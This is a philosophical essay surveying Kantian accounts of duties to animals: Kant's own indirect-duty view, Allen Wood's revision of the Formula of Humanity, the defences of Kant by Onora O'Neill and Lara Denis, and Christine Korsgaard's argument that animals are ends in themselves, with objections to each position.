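# Kantian accounts of duties to animals: Wood, O'Neill, Denis and Korsgaard

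## Kant's account of duties about animals

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that human beings owe no duties to animals. He still condemned cruelty to animals and praised gratitude toward them, but he thought that a person who is cruel to a dog violates a duty to human beings, and chiefly to himself, rather than to the dog. Many Kantian philosophers have found this hard to accept. Four of them have tried to defend, repair or replace the view from within Kantian ethics: Allen Wood and Onora O'Neill in a 1998 symposium, Lara Denis in a 2000 article, and Christine Korsgaard in *Fellow Creatures*, a 2004 lecture whose title she reused for a 2018 book.

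The debate depends on the distinction between duties *to* a being and duties *regarding* it. A duty to a being is one we owe to it, so we wrong it if we break the duty. A duty regarding a being concerns it, but we owe the duty to someone else. Broadie and Pybus give the example of a borrowed book in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974). If you promise to return the book undamaged, you have a duty regarding the book, and you owe it to the lender. Philosophers usually call a duty we owe to an animal direct, and a duty regarding animals that we owe to human beings indirect. Kant thought all our duties about animals were indirect.

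### Persons and things

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives several versions of the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality. The version that matters most for animals is the Formula of Humanity, which requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means (4:429, by volume and page of the standard German edition).

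The word "merely" is important, since we use taxi drivers and doctors as means all the time without wronging them. Korsgaard explains that we treat a person as a mere means when we use her in a way she could not possibly consent to. Force and deception are the standard cases, because they give the victim no opportunity to consent. Respect for humanity also requires that, other things being equal, we help people pursue their own ends when they need it.

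Kant uses "humanity" to mean rational nature, not the human species. Rational nature is the capacity to set ends by reason and to govern oneself by principles one can assess. This takes more than what Korsgaard calls intelligence, which a puppy shows when it meets a porcupine and learns to avoid porcupines. A rational animal is also aware that it fears the porcupine and feels inclined to run, so it can ask itself whether it should. Korsgaard believes that only human beings do this, though she allows that the question is empirical and that some other species might turn out to be rational.

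Kant argues for the formula in two steps. He thinks each of us necessarily regards our own existence as an end in itself, something that counts for its own sake. But every other rational being regards its existence in the same way and on the same rational ground, so the principle holds for all of us. Just before this argument, he divides beings into rational beings, who are persons, and all others, which are things and have "only a relative worth, as means" (4:428).

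A horse is therefore a thing in Kant's technical sense, as a stone is. But Kant also described animals as having sensation and choice, against the Cartesian view of them as machines, as Baranzke (2004) points out in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*. In a later essay on the beginnings of human history, he still drew the moral line between humans and animals just as sharply. He imagines the first man telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use and not for its own. From then on, Kant writes, man saw animals no longer as fellow creatures but as instruments for whatever ends he pleased, and he saw other human beings as his equals. Korsgaard opens her lecture with this passage.

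### Why Kant thinks we owe animals nothing

The *Groundwork* contains a classification but not much of an argument about animals. Kant supplies the argument in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), at 6:442. It goes like this:

1. A duty to a being is moral constraint by that being's will.
2. Only a rational will, one that can lay down moral laws for itself and others, can constrain us in this way.
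3. Animals have no such will.
4. So we have no duties to animals.

Kant adds that the being who constrains us must be one we can meet in experience. This also excludes duties to God and angels, and leaves human beings as the only beings we know of that we can have duties to.

Kant's argument that we have no duties to animals depends mostly on the claim that a duty to someone is constraint by that person's will. This claim comes from his idea of autonomy. Each rational being has a legislative will, which means that it gives the moral law to itself and to others through its own reason, rather than receiving it from an outside authority. If I owe you money, your claim binds me because you make it under a law that we both legislate. A dog can show that it wants its dinner, but it cannot legislate, so on this view it cannot put me under an obligation.

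Korsgaard points out that Kant begins with the capacity to obligate others and identifies being an end in itself with having that capacity. Animals lack the special value of an end in itself because they cannot obligate us. Kant does not start by assuming that they are less valuable than humans and then infer that they cannot obligate us. A critic therefore cannot answer this argument just by insisting that animal lives are valuable. The critic has to show either that a being can count for its own sake without being able to legislate, or that we can have duties for the sake of rational nature which we do not owe to any particular rational being.

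Kant knew that people feel they owe things to animals, and he attributed this feeling to an "amphiboly," a confusion of a duty regarding animals with a duty to them. Korsgaard describes it as a natural tendency to mistake an internal relation for an external one. I have a duty to myself that I can fulfill only in how I treat a dog, so I come to think I owe it to the dog. Nico Dario Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, adds that the error concerns the form of the duty and not its content. We are right that we ought to treat the dog with sympathy and wrong only about whom we owe it to. He compares the error to a stable illusion, which does not go away when someone explains it.

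Müller also finds a difficulty in this explanation. If a duty to a being simply is constraint by its rational will, then "a duty to a nonrational being" is a contradiction in terms, and Müller asks how a real duty could come to look like that. A square seen from an angle can look like a trapezoid, but it cannot look like a four-sided triangle. Kant might answer that our feelings of obligation need not be coherent. This seems right as far as it goes, since people once spent years trying to square the circle. But the answer is a particular problem for Kant, because he meant his moral philosophy to support ordinary moral feeling, and he would have to dismiss a common and steady feeling as confused.

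### A duty to oneself

Kant argues at 6:443 that a person who treats animals violently and cruelly "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering," and so gradually weakens a natural disposition that is very useful to morality in his relations with other people. When we see a creature suffer, we normally feel something unpleasant, and the feeling inclines us to help. On Kant's view, this sympathy does not make anyone moral, because a moral person acts from duty and not from feeling, but it does make it easier to do one's duty. Cruelty is therefore wrong because it damages a disposition that we owe it to ourselves to preserve.

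Kant gives a parallel reason for not wantonly destroying plants and crystals, which cannot suffer. We should protect our love of beauty, because the disposition to love a thing apart from any use for it promotes morality.

The practical rules in the same passage are more humane than one might expect from someone who classes animals as things:

- We may kill animals, provided that we do it quickly and without pain. Korsgaard adds that he ruled out killing for mere sport, and that he never directly took up the question of eating meat.
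- We may make them work, but not beyond their strength, and only at the kind of work that human beings have to put up with too.
- We may not perform agonizing experiments on them "for the sake of mere speculation," when we could reach the end without them. Kant leaves it unclear whether an experiment must fail on both counts before he would condemn it, so it is hard to know how much research the rule would stop.
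- We should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, just as if it were a member of the household.

That last phrase is less warm than it sounds in English. According to Müller, the German word, *Hausgenossen*, was a term for the lowest class of farm laborers, who owned no house or land and had no right to use the village commons. Members of the community could be grateful to such a person but did not strictly owe him gratitude.

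In Kant's best-known example, a man shoots his old dog because it can no longer earn its keep. In the version Broadie and Pybus quote, Kant says the man breaks no duty to the dog, because the dog "cannot judge." Kant still considers the act inhuman and thinks it damages in the man the humanity he ought to show toward mankind, since someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people too. In the same lectures, Kant tells how Leibniz carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it.

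Both stories come from notes that students took in Kant's ethics courses, so we should not rely on their exact wording. Baranzke treats the short section of the *Metaphysics of Morals* as the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorized. Some of the harshest and least careful statements occur only in the notes, including the remark, quoted in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014), that animals "are there merely as the means to an end. That end is man." Müller points out that the notes also attribute to Kant the claim that we owe all our duties regarding animals to other people, whereas in print he clearly says that we owe them to ourselves.

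Baranzke relies heavily on Kant's placement of animals under the *perfect* duties to oneself, the strict ones that leave no room for discretion. Kant regarded duties to oneself as the foundation of all the others, since I can recognize an obligation to you only because I can bind myself. She infers that he took cruelty to animals very seriously and must have had a stronger argument than the one about dulled sympathy, which was common in the eighteenth century and which William Hogarth had popularized in 1751 with his engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty*. The placement does show that Kant was not thinking only of harm to other people, but it does not supply a different reason, and the reason he states in the passage is the one about sympathy.

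When Kant calls something an indirect duty, he usually means that it is a means to fulfilling a duty, not strictly a duty itself. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, illustrates this with a debt. If I owe you money and can pay only by check, I have an indirect duty to write a check, but there is nothing morally good about writing checks. On his reading, treating animals decently is likewise a means of looking after one's own moral health, and nothing about the animal makes such treatment good. Arthur Schopenhauer had already objected to this idea, which he found revolting, in 1840. If Kant is right, he complained, "only for practice are we to have sympathy for animals," and human beings are the ones who really matter.

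### The objection from contingent psychology

Kant's prohibition on cruelty to animals may be insecure because it depends on a claim about what cruelty does to the person who practices it. Broadie and Pybus object that Kant does not try to justify this claim, and that it would not serve his purpose even if it were true. He wants duties that bind rational beings as such, but whether cruelty to animals hardens us toward people is a contingent fact about human beings. They also think his usual test, which asks whether we can will the principle of our action as a universal law, would not produce the prohibition. Someone could will without contradiction that everybody should treat animals as if they had no capacity for suffering.

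Suppose a man has no sympathy to lose, or has sympathy that nothing can wear down. He weakens nothing in himself by torturing a dog, so on Kant's account he seems to have no duty to stop. Wood, in a passage that Timmermann quotes, adds that if torturing animals happened to make us kinder to people, perhaps by letting us vent our aggression, Kant's argument would apparently give us a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Timmermann thinks that Kant is right about our actual psychology, and that people who mistreat animals are more likely to mistreat people. But the objection applies even if Kant is right about this, because our psychology could have been different, and the wrongness of torturing a dog does not seem to depend on it.

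In 1974 Robert Nozick raised a related doubt about the view that killing animals for pleasure is unobjectionable in itself but has an undesirable "moral spillover," because it makes the killer more likely to take human lives. He argued that if we may do anything at all to animals, a person who keeps the line between animals and persons clearly in mind has no reason to become brutal toward persons. Nozick did not name Kant, but readers have often taken the passage as a criticism of him.

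Nozick's objection mostly fails as a criticism of Kant. Müller replies that Kant does not think cruelty to animals is all right in itself. We owe the duty to ourselves, and a cruel person breaks it when he damages his own capacity for sympathy, even if he never meets another human being again. Keeping a clear line between animals and persons does not prevent this damage, because sympathy responds to suffering and not to rational status. A man can be sure that a dog is not a person and still deaden his response to pain by beating it.

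However, this reply does not answer Broadie and Pybus's objection. On Kant's account, cruelty to animals can be wrong without leading to harm to other people, but only if it damages the cruel person's own moral dispositions, and whether it does is a fact about human psychology. I think this is the most serious problem for the account as Kant left it.

A Kantian can respond to Kant's account in three ways. Wood revises what respect for rational nature covers by giving up what he calls the personification principle, Kant's assumption that we can respect rational nature only in persons. O'Neill and Denis defend Kant's account and try to show how much it demands of us. Korsgaard argues that animals, too, are ends in themselves.

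## Wood's revision and the defences by O'Neill and Denis

Wood agrees with Kant that only rational nature has absolute and unconditional worth, an idea Wood calls logocentrism. Kant, imagining the first man taking the sheep's pelt, concluded from this idea that animals are tools for us to use as we please. Wood disagrees with that conclusion. Garthoff reports in *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect* that Wood, in a 1998 paper, calls this the "ghastly inference" and tries to show that one can accept logocentrism without making it.

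In his later book *Kantian Ethics* (2008), Wood explains why he keeps reason at the center. Someone who sets an end judges that it is worth pursuing, and so relies on their capacity to judge what is good. Wood thinks they must esteem that capacity unconditionally. Every being that can set ends has the same ground for this esteem, whether it is clever or stupid, good or wicked. Other things, such as happiness, are valuable because of their relation to rational beings. Wood concedes that the argument shows only what we must presuppose when we set ends. Someone could still describe human action as a mechanical process, but Wood finds the Kantian description more natural.

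Wood proposes changing the Formula of Humanity. Kant tells us to treat humanity as an end "whether in your own person or in the person of any other," and these words limit the formula to rational nature in persons. This limit is the personification principle. Wood deletes the words, so that the formula requires us to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. According to Garthoff, Wood thinks Kant was already committed to the change, partly because Kant gave moral standing to human beings who are not rational.

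### Children and impaired humans

Kant calls small children persons (6:280), although he does not think they can set ends by reason or be morally responsible for what they do. He never explains why they count as persons. Wood considers and rejects two explanations.

One explanation for counting children as persons is that a human being has the same status at every stage of life, because he or she is the same being throughout. But a child who dies at three never becomes a rational agent, so on this explanation the child was never a person. Killing a child early enough would even remove the ground for objecting to the killing. The other explanation is that children belong to a rational species. Wood replies that we might as well call children adults because the mature members of their species are adults. He agrees with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer that species membership alone cannot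 be a reason for giving anyone moral status.

Wood's own explanation is that we can fail to respect rational nature in how we treat someone who lacks it. If we do nothing to help a child's developing reason mature, or do not care whether an injured adult recovers theirs, we show that we do not value reason. Wood calls such human beings persons "in the extended sense." They have the same dignity and the same right not to be killed as other persons, though we may make decisions for them. He generally grants this status only from birth, because giving it to a fetus would violate the rights of the woman who carries it.

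The case for animals depends on this step. If it works for a three-year-old, we can respect or disrespect rational nature in beings who are not rational, and we have no obvious reason to stop at human beings. However, the explanation relies on the fact that a child will develop reason and a patient may regain it. A dog will never develop or regain reason, and neither will some people with severe lifelong impairments, whom Garthoff lists among those Kantians have trouble accounting for. Timmermann suggests that human beings who will never have full autonomy probably ought to have the same moral status as animals.

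Wood could try to avoid this conclusion by appealing to the capacity to care about others, which, he notes, small children and Alzheimer's patients have. But some animals have it too, and he holds that no nonrational animal should count as a person, even in the extended sense. He would need another reason to rank the impaired human being above the animal, and he has already ruled out species as a reason.

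### Which capacities of animals count

Wood's argument about animals goes roughly like this:

1. We respect rational nature in a person partly by caring about her happiness. Other things being equal, we disrespect it if we frustrate her desires or make her suffer.
2. Many animals also have desires and preferences and feel pleasure and pain. These capacities direct an animal's behavior somewhat as reason directs ours, and they belong to rational nature as its parts or necessary conditions.
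3. So when we hurt an animal wantonly or maliciously, we act much as we do when we disrespect rational nature in a person.
4. We can therefore condemn the act for what it expresses about the value of rational nature, even though the animal is not rational.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Wood says Bentham is correct "not because Kant is wrong, but because Kant is right." He takes Bentham's point as a consequence of Kant's principle, while most readers take it as a rejection of Kant.

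Some capacities count for more than others. An animal that cares about its young, its companions or a human being has a larger and more immediate part of rational nature than one that only feels pain, so Wood thinks we have reason to be more concerned about it. An insect's preference for moving one way rather than another counts for much less. A chimpanzee's sense of itself might count too, if it has one. If research showed that some species was fully rational, Kantians should be the first to revise their rules.

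The extra weight for caring is puzzling. If a tortoise, which never tends its young, feels pain as intensely as a wolf, it is hard to see why the wolf's pain should matter more. Wood might sensibly reply that caring gives the wolf more ways to be harmed, for instance by losing its pups. But then the difference is explained by how much the animal can suffer rather than by its closeness to reason.

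Wood's account avoids the objection from contingent psychology. On this view, torturing a dog is wrong because of what the act expresses, even if it leaves the torturer's character unchanged. Wood also follows a remark in Kant's lectures that a dog's long service is an "analogue of merit," so an owner who throws away an old dog like a worn-out tool shows contempt for something we would have to honor in a person.

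### Should a part share the value of the whole?

Garthoff compares animal capacities to bridges. If we value the interstate highways because they make travel efficient, we have to value their bridges too, but we need not value a bridge that no road connects to the highways. In the same way, desire and pain might matter in us because our reason depends on them, and yet not matter in a dog. Having a body may also be necessary for human reason, but nobody concludes that we must value the bodies of trees or stuffed animals.

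Timmermann adds that Kant saw no necessary connection between reason and our animal needs, since God or an angel could be rational without them. He also doubts that respect for reason could move anyone to help a dog, because nothing essentially links dogs with reason. He thinks that if respect for reason could not move us to help, it could not oblige us to either.

Wood anticipates part of this. He denies that we must value everything reason depends on, and says we can treat the chemical prerequisites of life, for example, as worthless. He says we have to decide which parts and conditions of reason matter by interpreting what our conduct expresses, not by deducing the answer from a general principle.

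This partly answers Garthoff's comparison with bridges, which treats the capacities as useful to reason. Wood asks instead what attitude we show when we trample on them, and people can show contempt for something that is not there. A crowd that burns a flag insults a country that may be thousands of miles away. But a flag stands for a country by convention, and no convention makes a dog's pain stand for reason. A man who kicks a dog seems to show contempt for the dog. Wood needs his interpretation to be correct and not merely possible, and he says little about how we could tell. Garthoff claims only to have shown that the account needs more work, not to have refuted Wood. He would drop logocentrism and let consciousness count independently of reason.

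The duties Wood describes are also not owed to the animals. He says we have obligations "in regard to" animals but "toward" rational beings only. This wording does not fit Zhang's (2020) grouping of Wood with Korsgaard among the philosophers who construct a Kantian theory of direct duties. Timmermann is more exact when he says that Wood gives up the assumption that every duty must be a duty to some person or other. On this view, someone who tortures a dog violates a duty but may wrong nobody.

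### O'Neill on agents and their obligations

Onora O'Neill wrote the other half of the 1998 symposium. According to Zhang, she, Denis and Patrick Kain all object that revisions like Wood's depart from Kant's position and that the arguments for them fail. The first objection is weak, because Wood sets out to correct Kant. The second is more serious, and the trouble with bridges gives it some support. O'Neill writes, in a line quoted by Camenzind (2021) in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, that "claims on behalf of non-rational beings are easy to state" but hard to establish.

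The subtitle of O'Neill's paper is "Necessary Anthropocentrism and Contingent Speciesism." Timmermann reports that she distinguishes two roles of rational beings in Kant's ethics. They are the agents to whom moral commands apply, and they are also affected by one another's actions. These roles are easy to confuse, but the fact that only agents can have duties does not imply that only agents can benefit from them.

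O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, argues that all ethical reasoning is anthropocentric in one sense, because we address it to agents. We cannot ask a wolf to spare a lamb, and a utilitarian who counts the pain of every animal is still trying to persuade human beings. But theories that start from human agents differ in how far they prefer the human species. A Kantian can therefore accept this kind of anthropocentrism without being indifferent to animals. Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, defends Kant similarly, arguing that he was right to have an anthropocentric theory but was not a human supremacist.

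O'Neill starts from obligations instead of values or rights. She thinks realism about environmental values, utilitarianism and rights-based ethics all have difficulty covering the whole of nature. Utilitarians' subjective conception of value lets them count the pleasure and pain of animals, but Tonetto (2022) quotes O'Neill as saying that it limits what else they can value. O'Neill claims that reasoning from obligations gives "quite strong if incomplete reasons" to protect the natural world, including individual animals. She thinks it may establish much of what opponents of speciesism want, but admits that it cannot establish all of it.

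Baxter (1999), in *Environmental Ethics*, describes O'Neill's project as a search for the obligations that moral agents have toward each other with respect to the nonhuman world. Her test is whether a principle is universalizable, meaning that all agents could adopt it. Baxter argues that this test does not yield the obligations she wants. Cruelty to animals seems to be a hard case for it. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe anybody and lying would stop working, but people could go on being cruel to dogs even if everyone did it. Broadie and Pybus had already made much the same point against Kant. The test looks more promising for forests and fisheries, which all human agents depend on, than for a single dog.

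O'Neill thinks indirect duties are no weaker than direct ones. Timmermann quotes her as calling them "real duties that bind all who are capable of having duties." On her view, the owner of the old dog has a real obligation not to shoot it for no longer being useful, although he does not owe that obligation to the dog.

### Denis on duties to oneself

Lara Denis stays closest to Kant. Timmermann describes her 2000 article as a defense of the original theory and says that most other recent writers modify it. She accepts that all our duties regarding animals are indirect and argues that they are worth more than Kant's critics suppose.

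The theory Denis defends rests on a perfect duty to oneself, which a cruel person violates by dulling his own sympathy. Camenzind points out that this duty protects even animals that nobody owns, so Kant's view differs from indirect views on which cruelty is wrong only if a third party minds or suffers from it. On Denis's account, a man who shoots his faithful old dog violates his duty to himself to preserve the feelings that help him treat people well.

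Müller quotes Denis's claim that Kant's theory has "strong implications for our treatment of animals," and Denis believes that it condemns modern factory farming. She also argues that Kant goes further than utilitarians do, because he recognizes duties regarding insects. After reconsidering his view, she concludes that these are "genuine, well-grounded Kantian duties."

The argument about insects is weaker now. Camenzind notes that evidence for insect sentience has grown since 2000, and if insects can feel, utilitarians will count them too. He adds that Kant does not respect the worm that Leibniz put back on its leaf, but cares about the effect on Leibniz.

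Factory farming is a better test of the theory's scope. The theory clearly applies to the workers, who probably have to harden themselves to get through the day. It applies less clearly to shoppers, who never see the animals, since buying a chicken in plastic wrap does not obviously dull anyone's sympathy. A defender of Denis could reply that most shoppers know roughly what happens on these farms and have to keep it out of their minds, which itself deadens sympathy. That may well be true of many people. But then a shopper who honestly knows nothing does nothing wrong, and the seriousness of the wrong depends on the shopper's state of mind, regardless of how many chickens suffer. Müller argues more generally that Kant's view demands too little, and that a duty to cultivate sympathy cannot adequately replace moral status.

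### Are indirect duties real duties?

Timmermann believes that O'Neill and Denis both misunderstand what Kant means by an indirect duty. In his view, such duties are duties "only in a manner of speaking." Kant also says that we have indirect duties to promote our own happiness and to acquire wealth. These are good because they make it easier to act morally, and getting rich is not morally good in itself.

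The same goes for the debtor who can pay only by check. If he also has cash, Timmermann says, his indirect duty is to pay by one or the other, and the choice is morally neutral. The means should not appear in his maxim, the principle he acts on, because moral worth belongs to the maxim. Decent treatment of animals is a means in the same sense, so if neglecting it did us no harm, we would have no duty to treat them decently.

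Timmermann seems right about moral worth, since Kant's stated reason for condemning cruelty is its effect on the cruel person. But the example of the check makes the duty look more optional than it is. A debtor can choose how to pay, but someone with a perfect duty not to damage his sympathy cannot torture a dog and make up for it by visiting the sick. As long as cruelty dulls sympathy, he has to avoid it, and to that extent O'Neill can fairly call the duty real.

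A defender might also borrow from Wood, who reads Kant as treating kindness to animals as a perfection of character in itself, not a mere means, and cruelty as a failing in itself. However, Wood says that kindness is a perfection because it respects rational nature, and this explanation relies on his own revised principle. If Denis keeps to Kant's stated reason, her account still depends on a fact about human psychology. Camenzind thinks this complaint applies only to Kant's lectures, but the published passage also bases the duty on the claim that cruelty dulls our feeling for others' suffering.

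### How far Kant's texts reach

Camenzind grants that Kant's rules were progressive for their time. No current welfare law requires gratitude to an old horse, as Kant's rules do. But he thinks Kant's defenders exaggerate when they liken the rules to modern animal ethics. Matthew Altman, for example, writes that the rules' implications do not contradict theories of animal rights. Kant allows painless slaughter, but Tom Regan, the best-known advocate of animal rights, would forbid it.

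The comparison with utilitarianism fails as well. On Camenzind's reading, Kant permits a painful experiment if it serves an important purpose and researchers keep the harm to the minimum. A utilitarian would also ask whether the benefit outweighs the suffering. Kant cannot ask this, because in his theory the interests of animals have no moral weight of their own. Denis could still be right about factory farming, since Kant's ban on cruelty could apply there. But she has to argue from what the farming does to people, rather than claim that the animals' suffering outweighs the benefit of cheap meat.

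Finally, Camenzind doubts that Kant has shown that animals lack moral status. He compares animals to the passive citizens of Kant's political philosophy, such as women, children and servants, who are protected by the laws even though they take no part in making them. So even if only autonomous beings can bind one another, Kant still has to show that everything else has merely instrumental value, and that we are entitled to treat it accordingly. Camenzind finds no convincing argument for either claim.

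Kant could answer that the women and servants are rational and so have a claim to protection that animals lack, but he cannot say this about small children.

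## Korsgaard's argument that animals are ends in themselves

Small children are less of a problem for Korsgaard. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, her summary of the 2018 book, Korsgaard (2022) replies that an infant is a being at a certain stage of life, not a separate kind of being. Likewise, an adult with dementia is a rational being who can no longer function as one. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that animals, by contrast, lack reason, but she thinks his own argument for the Formula of Humanity shows that they are ends in themselves anyway.

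### Instinct, intelligence and reason

Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is whatever makes it occur to an agent to act, such as the sight of something edible or frightening. The principle determines what the agent does in response. An animal's principles are its instincts. If a cat's instinct is to chase small scurrying things, a passing mouse gives it an incentive to chase.

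Korsgaard thinks the cat is not a machine, because animals act in the same sense that people do. When you smell a pie baking, you may salivate and walk to the kitchen, but only the walking is an action, because you grasp it as an appropriate response to the smell. She admits that it is hard to say exactly how acting differs from merely reacting in a creature without reason. She also uses "instinct" more broadly than most people do, and counts what the puppy learned from the porcupine as a new instinct.

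Reason, the ability to question one's own principles, goes further than intelligence. After a few encounters with bees, an intelligent animal will avoid them, and perhaps other insects that look like them. A rational animal can wonder whether all striped insects sting, and investigate. Korsgaard suspects this is one reason humans seem so much more intelligent than other animals. Reason also allows a different kind of self-control. A hungry dog may leave the roast alone because its fear of its owner is stronger than its hunger, but only a rational being can leave it alone because taking it would be wrong.

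One of Korsgaard's reasons for thinking that only human beings are rational is that reason in this sense can explain other things that seem peculiar to us. Kant had already tried to derive romantic love, the sense of beauty and the fear of death from reason. Since animals cannot assess their principles, they have no moral obligations, and it would be silly to blame a cat for what it does to a mouse. But Korsgaard does not think it follows that we have no obligations to animals.

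### The argument of the 2004 lecture

Korsgaard finds Kant's universal law test of little use in judging how we treat animals, for much the same reason that O'Neill had trouble with it. Eating animals, hunting them and experimenting on them do not depend on any convention that could collapse if everyone abused it.

Even tricking an animal would probably pass Kant's universal law test. Korsgaard imagines a vivisectionist who lures a former pet to the laboratory table by calling "Here kitty kitty kitty" and offering it a treat. Cats would probably keep coming even if everyone did this. She concludes that the test is inadequate, since it also has trouble ruling out violence against human beings.

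She turns instead to Kant's argument for the Formula of Humanity. Her version goes roughly like this:

1. The things we want have no value before we care about them. We take them to be valuable because we want them, and not the other way around.
2. A rational being cannot pursue something without thinking it worth pursuing.
3. So when we pursue what we want, we treat our own interest in it as enough to make it worth pursuing. Each of us says, in effect, that what matters to me really matters, because I matter.
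4. Much of what we value in this way is good for us as animals. We want food, sex and play, and we want to avoid pain and injury.
5. So what we treat as an end in itself includes our animal nature, which the other animals share.

The third step makes us "sources of value," in Korsgaard's phrase. We pursue what we want and also expect other people to help when we need it, or at least to stay out of the way, so we make a claim on them.

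Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that all value comes from acts of valuing, and that only rational beings can perform the acts that create moral claims. Animal nature counts as an end in itself, she writes, "because our own legislation makes it so," not because we discover some precious property in animals. But she distinguishes the power to make a law from the reason for making it. Only a citizen with a vote can help pass a law against murder, but he need not vote for it only because he minds the deaths of voters. Similarly, we must be rational to demand that nobody torture us, but we do not object to torture only because it insults our rationality.

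Some of our desires are specifically human, such as the desire to do philosophy. Korsgaard thinks that even when we value these, we endorse the good of a creature that cares about its own good. This is the less obvious part of her case, since an opponent could say that in valuing philosophy we endorse precisely the part of us that a dog lacks.

### Mattering to oneself

Korsgaard's idea of a natural good comes from Aristotle, who thought of a thing as matter organized to do something. Whatever helps it do that is good for it. Rust is bad for a car in this sense, but a car exists to serve us, so the rust really harms us. A plant's function is to maintain itself and reproduce, so a drought is bad for the plant itself and not just for the gardener.

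An animal has a good in a deeper sense, because it can experience and pursue what is good for it. It generally finds what it needs pleasant and what damages it unpleasant, and it acts accordingly. This is what Korsgaard means when she says that an animal "matters to itself."

An animal can matter to itself without being selfish. A bird that wears itself out feeding its chicks is still pursuing its own ends. An animal also does not have to enjoy everything that is good for it. Cats generally dislike going to the vet, but they can feel the benefits of treatment.

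For Korsgaard, an animal doesn't have to recognize itself in a mirror to be an end in itself. Some animals that fail the mirror test respond to their names or know their place in a hierarchy, and many can tell when a threat is directed at them. Korsgaard thinks each of these abilities involves some sense of self, so she doubts that self-awareness can provide a sharp moral line. She allows that a richer sense of self might make it worse to mistreat some animals than others, if someone could work out the details.

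Utilitarians also start from pleasure and pain, but they give a different account of why these matter. Korsgaard complains in *Interview with Christine M Korsgaard animal ethics* that utilitarians treat people and animals as only the places where valuable things happen. On her own view, a dog's pain matters because it matters to the dog, and the dog itself matters.

### The argument in the 2018 book

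In the book, Korsgaard starts from the claim that everything good is good *for* someone and everything important is important *to* someone. She calls this "tethered" value. She argues that it therefore makes no sense to say that human beings are simply more important than other animals. We may be more important to ourselves, but there is no further point of view from which to rank us against them.

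If all goodness is goodness for someone, it is not obvious why my good should concern anyone else. Korsgaard responds with the idea that something can be good absolutely, meaning good from everyone's point of view, so that we can all include it in a good we pursue together. If my vegetable garden is good absolutely, you do not have to care about gardening, but you have some reason to want me to succeed and certainly a reason not to damage it. Korsgaard thinks we claim that our ends are good absolutely whenever we choose rationally, because we cannot act on a motive without endorsing it as good enough to justify what we do.

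Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, which anticipates the book's central chapter, uses the example of a garden to ask what sort of value we claim for ourselves when we choose. Once I decide to grow vegetables, I am committed to weeding even when I do not feel like it. When I weed anyway, I respect my own autonomy, because I obey a law that I made for myself. But respect for my autonomy cannot be why I chose to have a garden, since there was no law to obey until I had chosen. When I made that choice, my only reason for treating the garden as good absolutely was that it would be good for me. I was therefore claiming importance simply as a being for whom things can be good or bad, and a dog is also such a being.

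The garden argument improves on the lecture, which depended a good deal on what people happen to want. The garden argument depends instead on my reason for thinking something worth having, whether it is lettuce or a proof of a theorem.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has set out the book's argument as a series of premises. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. To choose an end rationally, we must already see it as good before we choose it.
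2. We cannot do that unless we regard ourselves, as sentient beings, as the kind of being whose natural inclinations it is good to satisfy.
3. A being of that kind has fundamental value.
4. We cannot regard ourselves as having fundamental value as sentient beings unless we regard other sentient beings as having it too.
5. So we cannot rationally decide to pursue any end unless we regard all sentient beings as having fundamental value.

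Birch thinks Korsgaard departs from Kant mainly in the first two premises. If our choices give our ends their value, then all the options are equally worthless until we choose one. Korsgaard wants our ends to look good before we choose them, and to explain this she needs a kind of value that we have before we exercise our reason.

One could reject the argument at the start. Birch doubts that eating a cake while thinking it bad to do so makes a person any less rational. Korsgaard would explain such cases as self-deception, but that seems too strong, because people often know they have no good reason for what they are doing. She could instead claim only that we treat our ends as good when we act for what we consider good reasons, and most of the argument would survive.

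### Does good for me become good for everyone?

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, thinks the problem lies in the phrase "good from everyone's point of view." When I act for a reason, I may well suppose that others could see that my action makes sense and would be worth doing for anyone in a similar position. But they can see this without themselves valuing my success.

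He imagines that you and I have each left some possessions poorly guarded, and that each of us has good reason to take the other's. We can each recognize that the other is acting sensibly, but this gives neither of us a reason to help the other, or even to refrain from stealing. So my choices may commit me to thinking that my ends make sense without committing me to thinking that they belong to a common good.

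This objection is serious, but if it works, it also blocks the argument that I must respect other people's ends. Godfrey-Smith says that his target is the Kantian starting point rather than its extension to animals. Korsgaard admits she is assuming that reasons are "public," meaning that they have force for all rational beings, and she defends this assumption in other works. She addresses the 2012 paper mainly to readers who already accept that human beings have claims on one another, and for whom the question is why the argument should stop at human beings.

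### Valuing the animal nature of rational beings

A member of the audience at the 2004 lecture suggested that Korsgaard's argument might not extend to other animals, because we may value only the animal nature of *rational* beings. On this view, I object to my own pain because it is the pain of a creature who can reason, and nothing follows about the pain of a pig.

Korsgaard replies that anyone who said this would be lying or deceiving himself. She compares him to a white man who claims to value only the freedom of white men. If a genetic test showed that he was really a black woman, he would have to agree that his freedom did not matter, and nobody believes he would.

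It is harder to imagine not being rational, so Korsgaard borrows a test from the philosopher R. M. Hare, at Allan Gibbard's suggestion. In the test, you are about to lose your reason, but you can decide now whether someone will torture you afterward. If you could not say that the torture won't matter, then you do not object to torture only as a rational being. Once you had lost your reason, you could no longer make a law against torture, but Korsgaard says that what the law requires would still hold.

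Hare's test works against someone who claims to care about pain only when it happens to a rational being. Most people would want to prevent the torture, and would not be reassured to hear that they would be unable to reflect on it. But in the test, you imagine *your own* torture. You might care about the creature on the table because it will be you, and still not care about a pig. To rule this out, Korsgaard has to show that your pain doesn't matter just because it is yours.

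### What must a rational agent value?

Birch thinks Korsgaard's opponent can grant that we often value ourselves as sentient beings, and needs to deny only that we *must*. Kant's argument is supposed to show what any rational agent has to presuppose in order to act at all, so pointing out that nearly everyone likes food and dislikes pain is not enough.

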